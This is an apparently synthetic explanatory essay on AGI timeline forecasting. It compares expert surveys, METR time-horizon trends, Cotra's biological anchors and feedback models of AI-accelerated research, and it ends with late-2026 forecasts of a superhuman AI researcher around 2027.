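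Disruption can't be the whole explanation. In Adamczewski's tables, the average chance within 20 years was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. If the assumption about disruption were the only difference, respondents would have to believe that a disruption severe enough to block full automation was at least 65% likely within two decades (1 − 12.3/34.7), which hardly anyone expects. The occupations respondents named as the last to be automated also count against the idea that they had robots in mind. The five largest groups of answers were, in order, computing and mathematics, the sciences, healthcare, management and the arts, none of which is a manual trade.

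The most likely large cause is therefore the earlier questions about occupations, probably along with some confusion about adoption. Respondents can easily read "every task" as "most things", but someone who has just picked the hardest job she can think of knows that FAOL has to wait for that job too. If this is right, respondents may have thought more carefully about FAOL than about HLMI, whose date Adamczewski found the press reports far more often. Putting the same list of occupations before the HLMI question would be a fairly easy way to test this.

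Researchers do revise the two dates similarly in response to news. From 2022 to 2023 the wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24 and the wait for FAOL from 142 years to 93, both drops of a little over a third. In the next survey the waits shrank again, by a quarter and a fifth respectively. Researchers seem to judge fairly consistently whether AI is moving faster than they expected, even though their estimates of how many years that translates into vary widely.

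### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, LEAP, avoids some of these problems by surveying the same people repeatedly. It includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-range predictions) and a sample of the public. Its eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

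LEAP's test for AGI, listed in the table of milestones, requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at a limited cost. The full wording also requires the system to be commercially available and sets the professional standard at its 2025 level. In a footnote to its report, the Forecasting Research Institute instead describes the test as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher bar, so a panellist who had it in mind would presumably have given a later date.

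Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. Assuming it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, and their median date was 2047.

Most readers will take 2050 to mean even odds of AGI by 2050, but that date assumes that AGI arrives this century. The experts' overall chance is 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. It reaches 50% at the 62.5% mark of the conditional forecast, as with the hypothetical forecaster earlier, which puts their unconditional median at about 2057. The superforecasters' median must likewise fall some years after 2047. (This treats the median answers as if one person had given them all, so it is only approximate.)

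The result is hard to reconcile with the AI Impacts survey. HLMI is a much harder test than LEAP's AGI, since it covers physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, so one would expect AGI to come first. Yet the panel dates AGI about fifteen years after the HLMI date that researchers gave in December 2024, even though the panellists had seen another sixteen months of rapid progress. Part of the difference may come from the economists and policy researchers on the panel, and part from having to wait until a majority agrees. But LEAP's date falls between the survey's HLMI date and its FAOL date of 2098, and there is no conflict if the FAOL date better reflects what AI researchers believe.

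Answers to another LEAP question suggest an earlier transformation. The panel uses a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity, level 9 a technology of the millennium such as agriculture, and level 10 something comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI will have reached level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance that it will have reached level 10. Together, these give a 35% chance of an event close to the usual definition of transformative AI. Yet the same panel's figures imply only a 20% chance of agreed AGI by 2039. Some of the gap comes from comparing an average with a median. The rest may reflect a belief that AI could remake the economy while still failing at some office jobs, or experts not checking that their own answers were consistent.

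LEAP surveys the same panel repeatedly, so it can also track changes in members' forecasts. Among panelists who answered the same question nine months apart, the mean expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Because the same people answered both times, a change in who replied can't explain the rise.

In LEAP's first wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 and asked experts to predict what share of the panel would, when the time came, pick each one as the best match. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute's report presented this as a 23% chance that the rapid scenario would happen, which is a different quantity.

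Those are different quantities. An expert could be certain that 2030 will look moderate but expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid anyway. She would answer 23% despite giving the rapid scenario no chance. Another expert might see a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will call it rapid, and otherwise expect nobody to. He would also answer 23%, so their answers don't reveal the difference in their views. After a critic raised the problem on the Effective Altruism Forum, the institute restored the original wording in its report and in its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. The blogger titotal seems to have helped bring about the correction, and later published a detailed explanation of the error. The AGI question is safer because it asks directly for a probability, but that is still the probability that a vote will go a certain way.

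### Metaculus

Anyone can make a prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus and revise it at any time, and the site's pooled forecast gives more weight to recent predictions. Its main AGI question defines AGI by four tests that a single system must pass. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it, assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, average 90% on a set of exam questions across dozens of subjects with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

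Outsiders could check most of this test without agreeing on what intelligence is, which is its appeal. However, it covers a model car and three other tasks, not the automation of work. In December 2024, as 80,000 Hours reported, the site's forecasters put a 25% chance on AGI by 2027 and 50% by 2031. As recently as 2020, their median had been about fifty years away. The AI Impacts respondents, answering in the same month, gave a date for HLMI that was eleven years later. The easier test explains some of that gap. Who the forecasters are very likely explains some of it too, since people who choose to forecast AI on a website are not a random sample.

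### Who gets asked

Grace has a good answer to the most common complaint about her surveys, that people worried about AI are more likely to reply. The invitation didn't mention risk, about 95% of those who answered one question in 2023 finished the survey, and most demographic groups responded at similar rates. Women responded at about 66% of the average rate, but they make up only about a tenth of the researchers the survey covers, which limits how much this can distort the results. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expected HLMI eleven years sooner than everyone else, so their underrepresentation would make the published date too late.

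According to Portfolio, the AI Impacts team itself points out a more serious gap. Leading AI companies publish less and less at the venues from which the survey draws its names, so the people who build the most capable systems are probably underrepresented. Their expectations are very different from other people's. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared staff at the AI company Anthropic with American adults. By 2030, 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery. More than half of the staff thought it would be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

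Company staff give earlier dates partly because they see unreleased models, which is a reason to believe those dates. Their dates are also earlier because they chose to work at a company that expects AI to be enormously important, which doesn't make the dates more credible.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews questioned 103 authors of AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% said AGI already exists, another 24% expected it within two years and a further 19% within three to five. That puts the median respondent's date around 2030, some twenty years before the LEAP experts' 2050, though the two groups answered within six months of each other. Cybernews asked only for a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and didn't require it to cover every occupation or set a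 limit on cost. With a sample of 103, the 22% could easily be 15% or 30%, but sampling error can't explain the twenty-year gap.

Some evidence suggests that AI experts are more reliable than superforecasters, at least over short periods. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous eighteen months of progress the most and AI experts less, and the 2023 survey's date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, about 2050, was more than twenty years too late. Correcting for these errors would move the dates in this section earlier, but it is harder to say by how much, because underestimating next year's models doesn't show how wrong a forecaster is about when the last occupation will be automated.

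## Dates from measured trends in AI capability

A survey can't correct an error that all its experts share, so some forecasters instead measure how fast AI is improving and extend the trend. They choose a quantity, choose the level that will count as the milestone, and work out when the trend gets there. If the quantity now stands at *h*, doubles every *d* months and has to reach *L*, then

wait = d × log₂(L/h)

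Kurzweil's dates have this form, with computing power as the quantity. In dates of this form, an error in *d* usually matters more than one in *L* or *h*.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a long draft report that also used computing power. Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated how much a machine needs to run a mind, whereas Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI. She took her reference points, or "anchors", from biology. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs while growing up. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second for about a billion seconds, this comes to 10²⁴ operations. The highest was the computation performed by every nervous system in evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ operations. Most of the others were estimates for training a neural network of roughly the brain's size. She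 gave each anchor a weight, and the median of the combined distribution was near 10³⁵ operations, hundreds of billions of times what OpenAI had used to train the language model GPT-3.

Cheaper chips, bigger budgets and more efficient algorithms would close the gap. Cotra extended those trends and got a median of about 2050 for transformative AI. But the lowest and highest anchors are 56 doublings apart, so even if the three trends together doubled effective computing power every year, switching from one to the other would move the date by 56 years. The median therefore depended heavily on the weights Cotra gave the anchors, which she chose using her own judgment.

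In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, partly because she was now forecasting a lower bar, AI that could take over AI research. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives her 2026 medians for "parity", the point at which an organisation would do better to fire all its people in a field than to go back to the AI of 2020. She expects parity in AI research in early 2030, and in mid-2032 across the whole industrial base that AI depends on, including mining and manufacturing. The second milestone is closer to the one she first forecast, and its date is about eighteen years earlier than her original median.

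### METR's time horizon

Forecasters who rely on computing power have to guess how much ability it will produce. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures ability directly, by the length of the tasks an AI can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) began with 170 tasks in software, machine learning and related fields, all of which a computer can score. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds, while speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length.

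AI models then attempted each task about eight times. They do worse on longer tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, and *β* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, *h*/4^(1/β), which Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, *β* is about 0.86. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours would then succeed 80% of the time on 24-minute tasks and 23% of the time on eight-hour ones.

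AI is usually several times faster than people at tasks it can do, so a model with a two-hour time horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. Its chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of around that length, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest.

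Finally, METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates. The horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. The trend is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with the horizon doubling every 207 days, or about seven months. The researchers trust this slope more than any one model's horizon, because a batch of unusually easy tasks would raise all the horizons together and leave the slope largely unchanged.

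Changing the tasks can still change the slope of the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about seven months, but for models released since 2023 it fell from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 on the new ones. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days. The new tasks lowered the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

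### Models outgrow the tests

Measuring a model's time horizon requires tasks that the model fails, and by February 2026 few were left. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66 (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). That range spans 3.7 doublings, or sixteen months of progress if the horizon doubles every 131 days. The lengths of the long tasks were also the least certain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated how long the others take.

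In May METR put Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. METR published its next major update on 20 November, after adding far longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on public models and warned that their abilities were becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

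METR has also tried a measure that doesn't run out of hard tasks, the "expenditure horizon". This is the budget at which a human and an AI would achieve the same improvement. On a smaller budget, the AI would achieve more. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Six AI models had horizons from $0 to $3,300. People needed roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, so even the best AI was competitive only for very small improvements. One contest is too little to establish a trend.

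### From sixteen hours to a working month

A working month is 167 hours, so an AI's horizon has to double log₂(167/16) = 3.4 times to get there from 16 hours. That takes about 15 months if the horizon doubles every 131 days and about 24 if it doubles every seven months. Counting from the spring of 2026, when Mythos Preview appeared, the horizon would reach a month in the summer of 2027 at the faster rate and the spring of 2028 at the slower one. The table gives the wait for other lengths, taking a year as 2,000 hours and a career as forty years.

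| 50% horizon | Doublings from 16 hours | Wait at 131 days each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working week | 1.3 | 6 months | 9 months |
| Working month | 3.4 | 15 months | 24 months |
| Working year | 7.0 | 30 months | 49 months |
| Career | 12.3 | 53 months | 86 months |

If Mythos Preview's true time horizon was 32 hours, each date moves earlier by one doubling time. Even without that change, the dates are earlier than those in METR's first extrapolation, in which Kwa and colleagues expected AI to complete month-long tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

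Cotra also underestimated this trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she says her median prediction for the end of 2026 was a 50% horizon of 24 hours, with a one in five chance that it would be below about 15 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours in February, and the estimate for Mythos Preview passed 15 hours in May. She doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, for much the same reasons as METR.

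### Has progress accelerated?

The choice between 131 days and seven months depends on whether the recent speed-up is real and will last. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in April 2026, fits eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability: METR's horizon on a logarithmic scale, a combined mathematics score, results on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch fitted each curve to the earlier data and scored its predictions of later models, mainly over the following six months, so that a curve could not score well just by matching past results. It then added another data point and repeated the test.

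Three of the measures had sped up since 2023, but WeirdML had not. The best predictor across those three was a pair of straight lines, rather than a hyperbola like von Foerster's population curve. One line was for ordinary models and the other for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. If this is right, a change in how companies build AI sped up progress once, and the trend doesn't imply that it will speed up again. But several curves that keep accelerating predicted almost as well, so Epoch couldn't settle on a precise growth rate.

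WeirdML, the exception, allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't targeted in their recent training. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which used AI estimates of how long people would need for the tasks, also found that a single trend fitted the results from June 2023 to February 2026, with time horizons doubling about every five months. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so companies can train a model by rewarding correct ones.

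Part of the speed-up might also come from the scale itself. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed most of that easy stretch between GPT-4 (4 minutes, March 2023) and OpenAI's o1 (40 minutes, December 2024). But over the next fourteen months they went from 40 minutes to 12 hours with Opus 4.6, doubling about every 100 days. Even the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, 5 hours, would mean a doubling every five months, still faster than the long-run trend.

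Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, five points above the previous best, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within a week. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* notes a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year means a doubling every 130 days. This is close to METR's 131 days, but the two figures are not fully independent because the rule comes from models that METR had tested.

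All these extrapolations also assume that AI's own contribution to research won't change the rate of progress. However, METR has estimated that Anthropic's version of the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because of AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

### Which level counts

No score on the Epoch index corresponds to human-level ability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two at the top of the index. Time horizons are easier to interpret, but nobody has established how long a horizon an AI would need to count as an Automated Coder, let alone as AGI. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, suggests that a year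 might be enough for almost anything, because people could split larger problems into year-long pieces. That seems plausible for a large but well-specified program, but less so for research, where the first year's results determine the second year's task.

The forecast date depends as much on how reliably an AI must complete tasks as on how long the tasks are. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is an arbitrary and low bar (Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*). The philosopher Toby Ord's paper *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) estimates that requiring 80% instead delays the date by about fourteen months, or two doublings at the older pace. If the logistic curve with *β* = 0.86 holds as far as 99%, the 99% horizon is about 200 times shorter than the 50% one, a gap of 7.7 doublings. An AI that does a month's work with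 99% reliability would then arrive around the spring of 2030 at the faster pace and in late 2032 at the slower, instead of 2027 or 2028. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more short tasks and a single broken one could distort the result.

Setting a higher bar for the milestone delays its date by a fixed number of doublings, which is not enough to put it a century away unless the trend also slows.

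### Which tasks count

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found the largest discrepancy in the other direction. He estimated that horizons are about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks for software tasks that are easy to check with few resources and need no new ideas. As of March 2026, he tentatively put the 50% horizon for such work at between one month and several years. On two large projects of his own, AI working almost alone did what he judged to be three to twelve months of useful work. His estimate is informal, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also describes agents that, when checking progress takes few resources, finish projects that would take experts days or weeks.

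Greenblatt's explanation is that an AI can write its own tests and revise its work until it passes them, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. He expects this to make each doubling easier than the last, because an agent that could notice and repair all its mistakes would have no maximum task length. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or nineteen months at the faster pace. For these tasks, AI had probably already reached the month-long horizon that the worked example puts in 2027 or 2028.

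METR researchers found that AI time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required operating a computer by looking at the screen than on METR's software tasks. Even within software, the horizon depends heavily on which people are timed. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as its maintainers did, and that AI performance was in line with the contractors' times. An AI with a "16-hour" horizon might therefore be doing what an experienced insider finishes in one to three hours.

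Data from inside AI companies also suggest shorter horizons than benchmarks do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their 50% horizon on that work was two or three hours. Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for faulty tools and unclear instructions, and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks give horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

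If every kind of work improved at the same pace, these gaps would only delay the date, by about two and a half years for a factor of 100 at 131 days per doubling. Kwa and colleagues found some support for this, since AI did worse on their messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. OpenAI's figures also fit the trend. Its agents succeeded on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, compared with 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length they could handle more than doubled in seven months. Naam replies that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. Four months is a short period, but the 80% horizon reflects reliability, which an employer would need before leaving the work to AI.

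Greenblatt thinks that judgment is improving substantially more slowly than general skill at carrying out tasks. If an AI's horizon on work requiring judgment is one hour, it would reach a working month in under three years at 131 days per doubling, but would take almost nine years at fourteen months per doubling. The date when AI meets a definition of AGI such as the Forecasting Research Institute's, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation, depends on the slower trend. METR began testing judgment in its capability updates too recently to show how fast judgment is improving.

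## Dates from models in which AI speeds up AI research

Straight-line extrapolations leave out AI's growing contribution to research. If better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI, these extrapolations place every later milestone too late. Some forecasters therefore include this feedback in their models and try to estimate how strong it is.

### The feedback equation

Let S be software capability, meaning how much AI developers can get out of a given amount of computing power. A standard equation from the economics of innovation gives its growth rate:

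(1/S) · dS/dt = c · R^λ · S^(−β)

R is the research input, which combines researchers' work with the computing power they use for experiments, and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra input speeds up progress at any one time. If λ is 0.5, doubling the input speeds up progress by only 41%, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of S slows progress by 29% unless the input rises.

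While people do the research, research effort R grows only as fast as companies hire staff and buy chips. If R grows at a steady rate, software capability S eventually grows λ/β times as fast, because at that rate the extra effort exactly offsets the extra difficulty. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r, which is the number of times software capability doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

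Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling S lets the same chips do twice as much research, so R rises in proportion to S. With a new constant k, the equation becomes

(1/S) · dS/dt = k · S^(λ−β)

This is the hyperbolic equation that von Foerster fitted to population, with a = λ − β. If r is above 1, a is positive and each doubling takes less time than the last. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, so if the first took a year, infinitely many would fit into eight years. In reality, some limit would stop the process first. If r is below 1, the doublings slow down even though machines do all the work. For example, if β rises to 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.

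Good's argument for an intelligence explosion left out β. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues from METR and several universities criticise him and later writers for treating full automation of research as enough for an explosion. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" in their mathematics because some people use it for any feedback and others only for fully autonomous research. They ask instead whether AI progress could keep speeding up with no growth in staff or computing power, which they call "self-sustaining acceleration".

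### Is r above 1?

When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year, which means efficiency triples. They assume that research effort also triples each year, because both staff and chips have grown roughly that fast. That gives r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, exactly on the boundary.

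AI doesn't yet do all the research, however, so research input doesn't rise in step with software capability. The paper therefore adds two further quantities, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index. From past models, its authors estimate that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by about 2.7 (the number e) adds 6.5 points to the index. Let u be the proportional rise in research effort that comes from one more point. Progress then sustains its own acceleration if

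r × 6.5 × u > 1

With r = 1, u has to exceed 0.15, so a model one point better must add at least 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain, which is about 9% per point when spread over the 16 points. The product on the left is then 0.56, so by this estimate the feedback is a little more than half as strong as it would need to be.

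Each number in that calculation could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, but they think u has been rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The figure for algorithmic efficiency covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. For the whole model-building process, the paper lists estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. If tenfold is right and research effort still triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold for u falls to about 7%, which the 9% would exceed.

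The growth in efficiency is uncertain partly because little is public about how much computing power has been used to train models since 2024. Outsiders calculate algorithmic progress as the improvement that computing power doesn't explain, so an error in the computing figures for recent models causes an error in r.

Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, which would lower r. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. In a July note on the paper, METR (2026) called the calibration "very loose" and said the evidence could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The available data suggest that the feedback is near the critical value but don't show whether it is above or below it.

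### The AI Futures Model

To estimate a date, a forecaster needs to know both r and when AI will be able to do the research. The AI Futures Project simulates the periods before and after that point together. Its model tracks "effective compute", the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so doubling the chips counts the same as finding a method that needs half as many. At each step, the simulation calculates the research input, improves the software accordingly, and increases the AI's contribution to the next step. The group runs it many times with different parameter guesses to produce a spread of dates.

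The model first estimates when the Automated Coder will arrive. The December 2025 version extends METR's time-horizon trend to a level that the group guesses is enough to replace a company's coding staff. It then adjusts the trend for a possible slowdown in chips and hiring, for AI's help with research, and for the chance that later doublings of the time horizon come more easily. An AI that beats people at tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, so the group thinks the trend must eventually bend upwards.

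Since nobody knows which horizon is long enough, the group added two other methods in August 2026, based on AI companies' revenue and on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simple form of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo, who then gave the earliest dates in the group, estimated that uplift was 2, that the doubling time was five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would therefore have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

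Once AI writes all the code, the simulated company can prepare experiments faster than its chips can run them. Its progress then depends mostly on research taste, because choosing better experiments gets more out of the same chips. This second stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), whose taste matches the best human researcher's.

The next stage is takeoff. In the fastest simulations, improvements in AI's research taste are enough to make each doubling of capability quicker than the last, without more chips or better coding. Whether that happens depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than good experiments become harder to find, which is much the same comparison as the one between λ and β.

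The results depend heavily on judgment. With Eli Lifland's parameters, the December 2025 model put the median for the Automated Coder in late 2030. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He also raised the model's probability that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year from 26% to 30%. He raised the probability that it would follow within three years from 43% to 60%, because the model leaves out robots, chip factories and the automation of the wider economy. The group says that only some of the parameter values come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

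### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

The most valuable missing data were about how much AI speeds up research inside the leading companies. Staff estimates of their own productivity are a poor substitute. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) said AI had made them about three times as fast but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. Even accurate figures for individuals would exaggerate the effect on a company's progress.

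Anthropic's engineers, for example, merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR (2026) calculates that if coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, the researcher's total output would rise by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.8, under a standard economic model. Other standard models also give a factor above 2, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. But research also needs chips. If, for illustration, labour and experiments count equally, research input rises by a factor of 2.8^0.5, or 1.7. Progress speeds up by less than that if λ is below 1.

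METR therefore looked for the effect on the models themselves. Anthropic let METR's researchers examine internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interview about 15 employees. METR published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main conclusion, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), is that on well-defined tasks Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The growth rate of Anthropic's capability index rose 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

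METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. Before METR's assessment, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was probably helping researchers too little to speed up progress much, and that an unusually large training run might explain Anthropic's recent jump. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration. The comparison period also includes the first reasoning models, so the one-off jump that Epoch AI found in earlier data can't fully explain it either.

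The estimate is still fragile. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, on which AI has improved fastest, and the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. He may be right, but readers have to trust METR's judgment of the most important evidence.

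Two other findings make the doubling more believable. Anthropic itself had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released its model Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July.

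Even a true doubling would not show that r is above 1. Adding AI assistance raises R, and a higher R speeds up progress whatever the value of r. If r is below 1, the faster pace fades as improvements become harder to find, unless companies keep adding staff, chips or better assistants. To show that r is above 1, METR would have to see the pace keep rising while those inputs stayed constant.

### The forecast of 10 November 2026

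Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts. They calculated that a doubled pace, with about 80% of the acceleration due to AI, means that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be otherwise. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) The same calculation gives about 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.4 at the top. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November below 4%. The 1.7 estimate puts AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of their AI 2027 scenario.

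All the authors now expect a SAR in 2027, whereas Kokotajlo had previously given it only even odds of arriving before 2029. Their estimates of the chance of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. That assumption could fail, because Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in September and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him.

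The group reached its dates by several routes.

| Method | What it assumes | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's taste keeps improving at the recent rate, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027, depending on the treatment of uncertainty |
| Labour uplift | Self-reported productivity gains keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation keeps changing as it has | Late 2027 |
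| Uplift per index point | Each point on the capability index adds a steadily larger gain in research speed | December 2027 if self-reports are accurate, July 2027 if all the speed-up came in the past 12 months |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Software improvements alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027, with superintelligence about a year away |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | Only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 count | February 2027 (median) |

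The dates agree fairly well, but the methods behind them share much of their evidence. Most rely on Anthropic's staff, Anthropic's tasks or METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, so one error in those data would move several dates together. Davidson's model gives an early date only if the feedback is strong enough, and Cunningham and colleagues could not settle whether it is.

Exponential growth in uplift, which gives the latest date in the table, may also be optimistic. Workers in METR's survey estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, but they expected only 2.5 by March 2027. The gain above 1 more than tripled in the first year, and they expected it to grow by half in the second. People may be bad at predicting this, and most of those surveyed don't work at Anthropic, but if they are right, uplift is already growing more slowly than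 an exponential.

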